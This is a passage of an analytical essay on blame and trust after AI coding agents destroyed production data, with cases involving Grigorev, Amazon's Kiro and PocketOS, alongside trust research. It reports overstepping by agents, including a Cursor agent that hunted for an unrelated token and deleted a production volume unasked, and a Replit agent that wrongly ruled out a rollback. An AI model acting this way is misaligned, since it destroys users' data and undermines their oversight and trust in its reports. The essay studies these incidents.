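| Destroy command | Could have shown the list he had asked for | Could have interrupted it | Deletion protection, an AWS setting he had not enabled, would have blocked deletion of the database |
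| Vanished snapshots | Could have checked for a separate copy before the command | Could have kept an independent backup | AWS could have kept the snapshots visible after the deletion |

Grigorev had a chance to intervene at every step, so he has good reason to blame himself. But the agent contributed more than he acknowledges. It had unpacked the archive itself, and he had told it to spare production. It then proposed a command whose effect depended entirely on which state file was in the folder. Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state in that folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. He meant this as a criticism of his own supervision, but it also describes a mistake by the agent that a competent engineer would have avoided.

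### Why Grigorev kept using the agent

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote in the post. He had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform, trusted backups without testing a full restore, and made the database too easy to delete. He told Rootly that he did not blame Claude, and that the real problem was a process that let it reach production at all. He also said he did not want to go back to the old way of working, because agents save him so much time. He gave the same reason to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, and urged others to learn from his mistakes.

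His behaviour was consistent with this. The newsletter issue that describes the deletion also mentions that Claude Code had helped him update teaching material for a workshop that week, though it needed "quite a bit of guidance". He placed a narrow restriction on agents, which could no longer execute Terraform commands. He would review each plan and run anything destructive himself, with new backups in place.

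In Tomlinson and Mayer's terms, Grigorev located the cause outside the agent, under his own control, and in conditions he could change. All three judgments favour delegating again. He still expects agents to make destructive mistakes, so he holds himself responsible for what they can reach. He told Rootly that a capable model that "wants" to delete a production database will find a way around a blocked command, so the answer is to deny it access.

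This is a reasonable position, but a person who values a tool has a motive to blame something else, and outsiders can't tell how much this influenced him. A user's own habits can be stable causes too. Grigorev kept both projects in the same AWS account, accepting some risk to avoid extra work for one person, and said he was probably still overconfident in his Terraform skills. Someone who blames a deletion on his own carelessness has no more reason to expect a better result next time, unless something now makes carelessness less dangerous.

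### Amazon and the meaning of "user error"

Grigorev had nothing to sell when he concluded that the agent was not at fault. Amazon reached a similar conclusion about outages in its own business, but it sells the agent involved.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the company's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their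 changes. The reports describe an interruption, not a permanent loss of data, so the case is mainly useful for the argument over blame.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports Amazon's statements that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

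The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. Amazon's statement did not deny that Kiro had made the change, and the newspaper's sources also said the agent's permissions were too broad. Those permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. As Amazon argues, an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it too, but Amazon offered no evidence about whether an engineer would have chosen to. "User error" may fairly describe the permissions without settling whether the agent's judgement was also at fault.

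Part of the dispute was over wording. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So the denial was about which division had the incident, and it didn't rule out that AI had played a part.

A second dispute followed in March, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the phrase disappeared before the meeting it was written for. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, admitted that the company had not fully established safeguards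 for using generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still maintained that "the cause was unrelated to AI". That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the bad advice contributed to the incident, even if the engineer should perhaps have checked it and Amazon's systems should have contained the damage. Amazon also denied having introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, and pointed out that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims. Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, was unimpressed by the rebuttals and judged that the company had moved from "informing" to "coping" (Quinn, 2026,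 *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*).

Both sides had an interest in where the blame fell. Amazon sells Kiro, so an outage blamed on it is bad publicity, and the employees who spoke to the newspaper were under pressure from Amazon to use it. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking it closely. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they stopped reviewing code. If so, the error was not only the user's, because Amazon chose the tool, encouraged its use and decided who had to review a change. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that it also thought more needed fixing than one engineer's settings.

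Without published logs, an outsider can't tell how far the agent was at fault in either failure. A customer deciding whether to use Kiro would need to know how often it deletes a working environment when it has permission to, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper gave a figure.

### Whether the user or the vendor should answer for it

There is a good argument for holding the user responsible. The user chooses which credential the agent gets, and usually knows better than the vendor which data matters and whether another copy exists. Often the user can also take the cheapest precaution. Following the agent's advice would have cost Grigorev $5 to $10 a month. An agent can't pay compensation, and blaming it doesn't make the next user more careful. The trade press often takes this view. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes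 Grigorev's case to "improper supervision".

The argument for sharing the fault is that a vendor that advertises a safeguard invites customers to depend on it. If the safeguard turns out to be missing or weaker than advertised, the customer's reliance was reasonable, and part of the fault moves to the vendor. Jer Crane, who lost a production database at PocketOS, put much of the blame on the suppliers of his coding tool and hosting. Vendors also choose the default settings and see failures across all their customers, while each customer sees only a few. Anthropic, for example, knows from its own figures that many people run Claude Code with nearly all checks off.

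This counts strongly against Replit, which had no way to enforce Lemkin's freeze and whose agent wrongly ruled out a rollback. It counts much less in Grigorev's case, because he switched off a check that Claude Code provides and rejected advice that would probably have saved his database. AWS might share a little of the fault for deleting the snapshots along with the database, though its staff told him that the request it received was clearly to delete everything, and AWS's hidden copy let him recover the data.

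A user can decide who was responsible for preventing the loss and who should pay for it, and still not know whether to delegate again. That decision depends on which causes are still in place. For example, a user may be entirely to blame for giving the agent a dangerous credential, while the agent remains just as likely to misuse the next one.

Experiments suggest that people may blame a machine too little when a human has also made a mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked participants about hypothetical accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only the person or only the machine had made an error, participants blamed the one that erred more. When both had, they blamed the machine less. Deletions by agents nearly always involve some human mistake, such as an untested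 backup or a password left in a folder. If the same tendency applies to them, observers will often settle on "user error" and pay too little attention to what the agent did.

People do blame AI systems, though. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 participants, on bail decisions where a person or an AI system did the same task. Participants blamed the two to a similar degree, but held the person more responsible for what should happen in future. Grigorev similarly took responsibility for preventing a repeat. Participants in both experiments were judging people and AI systems they didn't know, so they had no useful tool of their own to defend.

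### How an explanation can raise trust too far

Settling on a cause gives a user an explanation for the failure, and having an explanation can itself make an agent seem more trustworthy. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer for each slide, and the students decided how far to rely on it.

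The students began by assuming that the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more. The explanation corrected their distrust of reliable aids, but it could also lead them to trust poor aids too much.

The students had little at stake, but users face a similar risk after a deletion, because explanations come quickly and from several sources. Replit's chief executive said that the agent lacked the right documentation, Amazon pointed to a misconfigured role, and Grigorev worked out that a state file had been swapped. Each explanation makes the event less mysterious, but could be true without making the agent more reliable.

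A true explanation helps if the user acts on it. Suppose an agent deletes something important once in 500 cleanup jobs, and the state file was missing in four out of five of those cases. A user who learns this and checks for the file before each job cuts her risk to about one in 2,500. If she changes nothing, her risk is still one in 500.

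## How far a failure lowers trust and how trust returns

An explanation can change how a user sees a failure, but trust also depends on the agent's record. Trust usually falls when something visibly goes wrong, and it may rise again as later tasks succeed. Researchers have measured both the fall and the recovery since the early 1990s, first in simulated factories and more recently with language models. Nobody in these experiments lost their own data, so the results are more useful for predicting whether trust will rise or fall than how far it will fall after a real deletion.

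### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

For his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), John Lee ran four experiments in which people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave each of three controllers on automatic or work it by hand. Lee introduced faults and had the operators rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

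In the first experiment, a fault's effect on trust spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous, so a single rating immediately afterward would have missed part of it. Lee and Moray described this pattern with a formula in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). The formula calculates an operator's current trust from her trust a moment earlier, how well the task is going and whether a fault has occurred. Because earlier trust is one of the inputs, trust recovers only gradually once the controller is working normally again.

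In the second experiment, operators tended to use automatic control when they rated their trust in it above their confidence in doing the job by hand. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Without the bias terms, trust and self-confidence would explain less. A third experiment reproduced the result with different faults and showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

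This comparison helps explain how a failure can lower trust without changing what a person does. In the invented case of the bookings table, Ines had little trust in her agent but even less in her own ability to finish the job by hand in time. The real cases also fit, since Lemkin had no practical way to build his apps himself and kept using Replit, while Grigorev, who knows Terraform well, went back to doing the Terraform work himself. Both men had other reasons for their choices, and two cases are too few to test the rule.

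Muir and Moray reported similar results from a simulated pasteurisation plant in 1996. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to work manually when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less the more they trusted it. Lee also saw operators check untrusted controllers more often in his fourth experiment. Some loss of trust after a deletion may therefore be useful, because it makes the user check the agent's next actions more closely.

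The link between distrust and manual control may not hold for everyone. When other researchers later repeated the plant task with students, the students used automatic control more than manual control, contrary to the 1996 pattern. Switching to manual control was also easy in the plant because the manual controls were always available. A developer who takes a database migration back from an agent may need a day to do it, which makes distrust harder to act on.

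### Abandoning a better forecaster after seeing it err

An operator who can switch back and forth will learn whether the automation has recovered, but one who drops it completely may never find out that it would have served her better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people do this, and its title is now the usual name for avoiding an algorithm that outperforms the human alternative.

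In three of the five studies, with 361, 206 and 354 people in a university laboratory, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. In the other two, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before any money was involved, some participants practised and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate the model was, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, which were the participant's own in four studies and someone else's in one.

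The model was more accurate than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's when predicting student outcomes, and 90% to 97% more when predicting airline passenger numbers. But in all four studies that varied what people saw before choosing, those who had seen the model's forecasting performance were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the human and model forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Those 610 were still among the least likely to bet on the model.

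Participants seemed to count errors against the model more heavily than against people. In the first study, those with no experience of the model rated their confidence in it at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only its forecasts. Seeing a person make larger errors significantly lowered confidence in human forecasts in only one of the four studies. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of those with equal confidence bet on the human. A user may therefore stop delegating after a failure even if she still thinks the agent is as good as she is.

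This evidence has some weak points. In the smaller airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win, although it was clear in the larger repeat. Participants also had little money at stake. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own $1.38, so anyone who chose their own because they liked making predictions gave up only 40 cents. And participants had to use the same forecaster for all the paid predictions, whereas a user can keep an agent for some tasks and not others.

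Algorithm aversion is also harder to identify after a deletion. Dietvorst and colleagues could call avoiding the model an error because they knew it was more accurate. Its predictions for the students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so one more ordinary miss revealed little. A deletion, however, can reveal a defect the user didn't know about. If she then stops delegating, she is averse in their sense only if the agent would still have been the better choice, given both the damage it may do and the time it saves.

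People get worse results when they avoid an algorithm that is better than the alternative. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, cites a survey of 240 firms. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) also tested a remedy in three studies with paid forecasting tasks. They let some participants adjust the algorithm's forecasts, for example by moving a prediction up or down a few points. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. Their adjustments often made the forecasts worse, so the benefit came from continuing to use an algorithm that forecast better than they did. A confirmation prompt may likewise make users more willing to keep delegating, even if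 they catch no mistakes with it.

### Following a robot that had just failed

Georgia Tech's 2016 paper *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, by Paul Robinette and colleagues, found something close to the opposite. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

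The conference paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports a main experiment in which a robot guided 26 volunteers, performing poorly for half of them. Soon afterward, while the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly.

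The remaining volunteers took part in versions of the experiment where the robot failed in other ways. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette had expected volunteers to ignore a robot that had already proved unreliable.

The set-up differed from the forecasting studies in at least four ways:

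| | Forecasting studies | Evacuation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong choice | Part of a bonus of at most $10 | Apparent danger from a fire |
| Pressure | A survey question | Smoke and an alarm |
| Alternative | Named in the question, beside the model | A marked exit that nobody mentioned |
| Earlier failure | Errors at the same kind of forecast | A detour or breakdown on the way to a meeting |

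Time pressure is a more plausible explanation than high stakes alone. Everyone followed the robot, although people who fear for their lives have more reason to avoid a guide that has just got lost. The researchers suggest that in an emergency the robot became an authority figure, which people are more likely to trust when they have to act quickly. Georgia Tech adds that in simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This supports the time-pressure explanation, but a simulation differs from a smoky corridor in more than urgency.

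A visible alternative probably matters too. The forecasters had to compare two options before they could continue, while the volunteers had to think of the other exit themselves as a brightly lit robot pointed elsewhere. The robot's earlier failure was also less relevant to the decision, because someone could reasonably suppose that a robot built for emergencies could find the emergency exits even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. Following it may not have required much trust either, because students in a university building may have assumed that the staff would keep them safe.

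Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so the experiments don't show which mattered most. But Pochampally and colleagues cite a model by Hoff and Bashir that makes the contrast less surprising. It separates a person's general disposition to trust, what they have learned from experience with a system, and the situation they are in, which can change their trust regardless of their disposition.

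A user who loses data could pass through both situations. During the incident, the system is down and the agent is offering the next command. Grigorev watched his agent create resources he did not want, and later the same evening he let it run the destroy command. A week later, with time to think and the option of doing the work by hand, a user might refuse to give the agent even a job it does well. If so, she would trust it too much during the emergency and too little afterwards. This is a guess based on two dissimilar experiments, but it is a good reason to wait until the incident is over before deciding what to delegate.

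### A formula for losing and regaining trust

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang offer a formula for how one person's trust changes with each success and failure. They built it to have three properties that earlier experiments had reported:

- Continuity: trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before.
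- Greater weight on failures: a bad experience usually changes trust more than a good one.
- Stabilisation: trust settles down as a person gains experience with the same machine.

The formula treats a person's trust after task *i* as a number tᵢ between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). It describes tᵢ with a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1:

tᵢ ~ Beta(αᵢ, βᵢ)

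The two positive numbers αᵢ and βᵢ set the curve's shape. Roughly, αᵢ adds up the evidence in the robot's favour and βᵢ the evidence against it. The predicted trust is the average of the curve:

predicted trust = αᵢ / (αᵢ + βᵢ)

After each task, one of the two numbers grows:

- If the robot succeeds (pᵢ = 1), then αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + wˢ and βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁.
- If the robot fails (pᵢ = 0), then αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ and βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + wᶠ.

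Here pᵢ is the robot's performance on task *i*, and αᵢ₋₁ and βᵢ₋₁ are the values from before that task. The weight wˢ is how much a success adds for this person, and wᶠ is how much a failure adds. The raised letters are labels, not powers. The starting values α₀ and β₀ represent the trust she brings to the first task. The starting values and weights differ from person to person, so the method estimates all four for each individual.

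Suppose that wˢ is 20 and wᶠ is 50, values from one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, and that a user starts with α₀ = 60 and β₀ = 40. Her trust is then 60/100, or 0.60. Ten successes raise α to 260 and her trust to 0.87. One failure then raises β to 90 and cuts her trust to 0.74. Her trust returns to 0.87 after 17 more successes in a row.

If the same failure comes after 100 successes, her trust drops only from 0.98 to 0.96, because each event counts for less in a large total. But a full return to 0.98 now takes 129 successes. According to the formula, trust drops less after a long good record but takes longer to recover fully.

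Failures do not always have the larger effect, even when wᶠ is greater than wˢ. If trust is already very low, there is little left to lose, and a success can change it more than another failure would. Over a long series of tasks, trust approaches a fixed level:

r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

Here r is the robot's reliability, the probability that it succeeds at a task. With the weights above and r = 0.90, trust settles at about 0.78. If a person gives failures extra weight, her trust can therefore stay below the robot's true reliability however long she uses it. The formula describes only her trust, so how often the agent will fail has to be calculated separately.

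The formula also has no term for time, and only successes raise trust. If a user stops delegating after a deletion, she sees no successes, so her predicted trust stays where the failure left it. If that trust is too low, she can correct it only by trying the agent on something harmless or learning from other people's results, whereas a user who trusts the agent too much will keep using it and see it fail again.

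Guo and Yang tested the formula on existing data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. Automatic alerts from the drones were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials over about an hour. In the main test, the formula received a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's older formula had an error of 0.101, though Guo and Yang had altered it to use only the robot's record of success and failure.

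Not all participants behaved as the formula predicts, and a statistical analysis sorted them into three types. The trust of a "Bayesian decision maker" changes with the robot's performance and gradually settles. The trust of an "oscillator" swings widely throughout. The trust of a "disbeliever" is low from start to finish, and four participants almost always reported very low trust.

These types are rough. The sorting used each person's average trust and how badly the formula predicted their ratings, so an oscillator is largely someone the formula fails to predict. Some oscillators may have had good reasons for changing their minds, and others may have used the rating scale carelessly. Guo and Yang suggest that the types may reflect people's general willingness to trust machines, but they did not test this. If some users of AI agents are disbelievers, a run of successful tasks may do little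 to win back their trust.

The formula fits a missed drone alert better than a deleted database. It gives all failures the same weight, so a typing error and the loss of two years of records would lower trust equally. It assumes that the robot's ability is constant, but vendors replace the model behind an agent every few months. It also assumes that the person learns at once whether the task succeeded, but a user may not notice a deletion for days. The order of events doesn't matter in the formula, because a failure has its full effect immediately and later successes only dilute it. By contrast, Lee's operators took several trials to react fully to a fault.

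### What recent experiments with language models add

A recent experiment supports the idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three kinds of task and a simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of 30 trials, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer.

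Participants delegated more when they thought the assistant was accurate, and less when they felt confident in their own ability. In a statistical model with both measures, going from no belief in the assistant's accuracy to complete belief multiplied the odds of delegating by almost seven. Going from no self-confidence to complete self-confidence divided them by nearly five.

The experiment also measured how quickly people learn from an assistant's record. It compared their learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief. Participants changed their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. This result and the forecasting studies, in which people reacted to errors by dropping the model, can both be true, because a small drop in trust can reverse a decision if the user was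 already close to indifferent between the agent and doing the job herself. The main analysis of Biswas and colleagues also pooled successes and failures, so it does not show whether failures counted for more than successes.

Trust carried over between unrelated tasks. Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. After a deletion, a user may also lose some confidence in the agent's writing or test code, even though the deletion is weak evidence about how well it does those tasks. Good performance carries over too, so a user may give an agent that writes excellent code more trust with a database than it has earned there.

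Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied conversations in which a language model can argue for its answer. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts. Each then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

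The students only partly adjusted to how reliable the model was. When a consistently right model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For a consistently wrong model, the figure fell from 56% to 35%, but it rose to 61% in the fifth conversation, after four wrong answers in a row. The researchers had saved a question each student felt unsure about for that conversation, and people with little confidence in their own answer are easier to persuade. The students knew the model was unreliable, and rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Like Lemkin, they said they had little trust in the AI but still relied on it when they had little confidence in the alternative.

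When people across the experiments received feedback, they adopted a helpful model's answer 67% of the time and an unhelpful model's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. So trust depends partly on whether users can see an agent's mistakes. A deleted production database is hard to miss because the website stops working. But if the agent deletes old records that nobody opens until the end of the year, the user may go on trusting it as much as before.

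The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisors and gave mixed support to the idea of algorithm aversion. Participants followed the language models 83% of the time and the human advisors 65%, which doesn't look like a general dislike of algorithms. But a good record made more difference for a language model than for a human advisor. This could mean that errors reduce trust in a language model more, as Dietvorst and colleagues found for their statistical model, or that successes increase it more. The experiment also doesn't directly repeat the 2015 studies, because participants did not have to choose between a person and an algorithm after watching both make errors.

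None of these assistants took any action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied something closer to delegation. Its 248 participants worked with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in current agents. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday job, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could only watch.

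Most participants trusted flawed plans. Three of the six jobs came with a flawed plan, and in the groups that could not edit it, only 3% to 21% of participants said they distrusted it. The plans were tidy and plausible, which probably hid the flaws. A user who carefully reads an agent's plan after a deletion may therefore miss a flaw in it and still feel reassured.

Control over the plan or its steps had no significant effect on how much people trusted the agent, or on how well their trust matched the quality of its work. It also made them less confident in the outcome. This does not support the earlier finding that slight control makes people more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm, but it is not a fair test of that finding, because participants had to use the agent and the researchers had not first shown them that it made errors. The share of correct results rose from 6% to 23% when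 people could correct each step of a trip-planning job, but fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit a faultless plan for setting an alarm.

People's own accounts vary more than these averages suggest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about language models stating false things as fact, 49% of participants said such errors had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who lost trust had not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example, while others described a gradual decline. Only 3% expressed unrestricted trust, so many may have already expected some false statements, but a deletion might still surprise them.

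These recent studies retest only part of the older work. They support the comparison between trust and self-confidence, and they show that trust in a language model can fall as its errors become visible. None of them repeats the evacuation experiment by having an agent that has just failed give directions under pressure, tests whether people watch an agent less as their trust in it returns, or fits Guo and Yang's formula to people who work with a language-model agent for months. The biggest gap is recovery after serious damage, because no participant saw an agent destroy something they needed and then had to decide over the following weeks whether to use it again.

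## Judging the apology, the explanation and the fix

Users can regain trust by watching an agent succeed at later tasks, but this is slow. After a deletion, they usually see quicker attempts to restore their trust. The agent apologises, its vendor or the hosting company apologises or explains what happened, and somebody changes the system. An agent's apology changes nothing on the server. An explanation can help the user avoid another deletion with the same cause, if she acts on it. A change to the system can make another deletion less likely or less harmful, even if nobody apologises. The apology, explanation and fix often arrive within a few days of each other, so a user can easily feel reassured without knowing which one reassured her.

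### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss of the company's production database to Friday, April 24, 2026. The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion, while the data was still missing.

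PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Deleting the volume required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company didn't know the token could also delete production volumes.

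The agent then sent one command to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same place, as its documentation disclosed. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old.

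On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and contacted a lawyer. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed that the restoration took 30 minutes from when his team connected with Crane. But Crane had already waited more than 30 hours by then, and PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that he was up for two days straight. It is unclear why they took so long to connect. Crane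 writes that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and that Cooper replied, but he complains in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly.

The copy that saved PocketOS had existed the whole time, because Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. But for more than a day, nobody at Railway could tell Crane whether those backups would help him. A customer who judges Railway's recovery by the 30 minutes alone will therefore overestimate its speed.

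### What Railway explained and what it changed

Railway published its explanation the following Tuesday. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used an older API command that deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay and now delays the deletion of backups too. The post contains no apology, although Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reads it as an admission of some fault.

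Crane had listed five things that he thought any vendor should provide before inviting agents to use a service that can destroy data. Railway's post answers some of them better than others:

| What Crane asked for | Railway's response |
|---|---|
| A confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself | None for the API, but the user has 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Narrower tokens already existed; Railway will make the choice clearer |
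| Backups kept apart from the original | Deletion of backups now delayed; separate disaster backups already existed |
| Published recovery times | None given |
| Protection that does not depend on instructions to the model | The delay applies whatever the model does |

Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that some work only within one workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He also concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose, and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Both men may be partly right, because Abdelwahab mostly distinguishes tokens by how much of an account they cover, while Crane wanted one that could only change web domains.

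Railway's change would have made this deletion easy to reverse, and it works however badly an agent behaves. But it didn't address part of the cause, which was that the agent had gone looking for a credential nobody had given it and used it on a guess. Only Cursor and Anthropic could do much about that, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a Railway service with a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for them to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because PocketOS's agent bypassed the routes Railway had designed for safety, and another agent could do the same if it found a powerful token on the user's machine.

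Other customers judged the same fix without having lost anything. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would act on the incident and, after hearing about the two-day grace period, answered "Perfect, thank you!" Someone else in the thread had already added a separate backup after reading Crane's post, but still thought the tokens were dangerous. A separate backup protects more than the grace period does, because it would still help a customer who noticed the deletion on the third day.

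### Crane's complaint and his decision to continue

Crane was angriest about the safeguards the vendors had advertised. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production system, and he had also written safety rules for the agent. Railway sold volume backups as protection against data loss. When someone suggested he was blaming everyone except PocketOS, he asked whether a driver is at fault when the airbags she paid for don't exist. He also accepted that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a production key on a company computer.

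The airbag comparison suits Railway's backups well, because most people would expect a backup to survive the deletion of the original, even if the documentation contains a warning that it won't. The comparison suits Cursor less well. Crane quotes the company as advertising guardrails that "can" stop a destructive command, and he does not say whether he had set the agent to ask before running one.

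His anger at Railway faded quickly. On Saturday he had said he was appalled by the company's response and suggested that readers reconsider their hosting. Once the data was back, he wrote that he had "always LOVED" Railway's service and wanted to help improve its tools. He posted this before Railway published its account of the fix, so getting the data back probably changed his mood more than the new safeguard did, although Cooper may have told him about the safeguard privately.

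Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day for everything the company does. He added that people don't fully understand the risks, citing his own belief that he had been protected. His answer was about AI in general and doesn't show whether he kept using Cursor or gave an agent access to production again.

### When apology works better than denial

Psychologists have tested which responses restore trust between people. In two studies reported in *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), participants assessed an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a previous employer. The alleged cause was either inadequate knowledge of the tax rules, a failure of competence, or a deliberate choice, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

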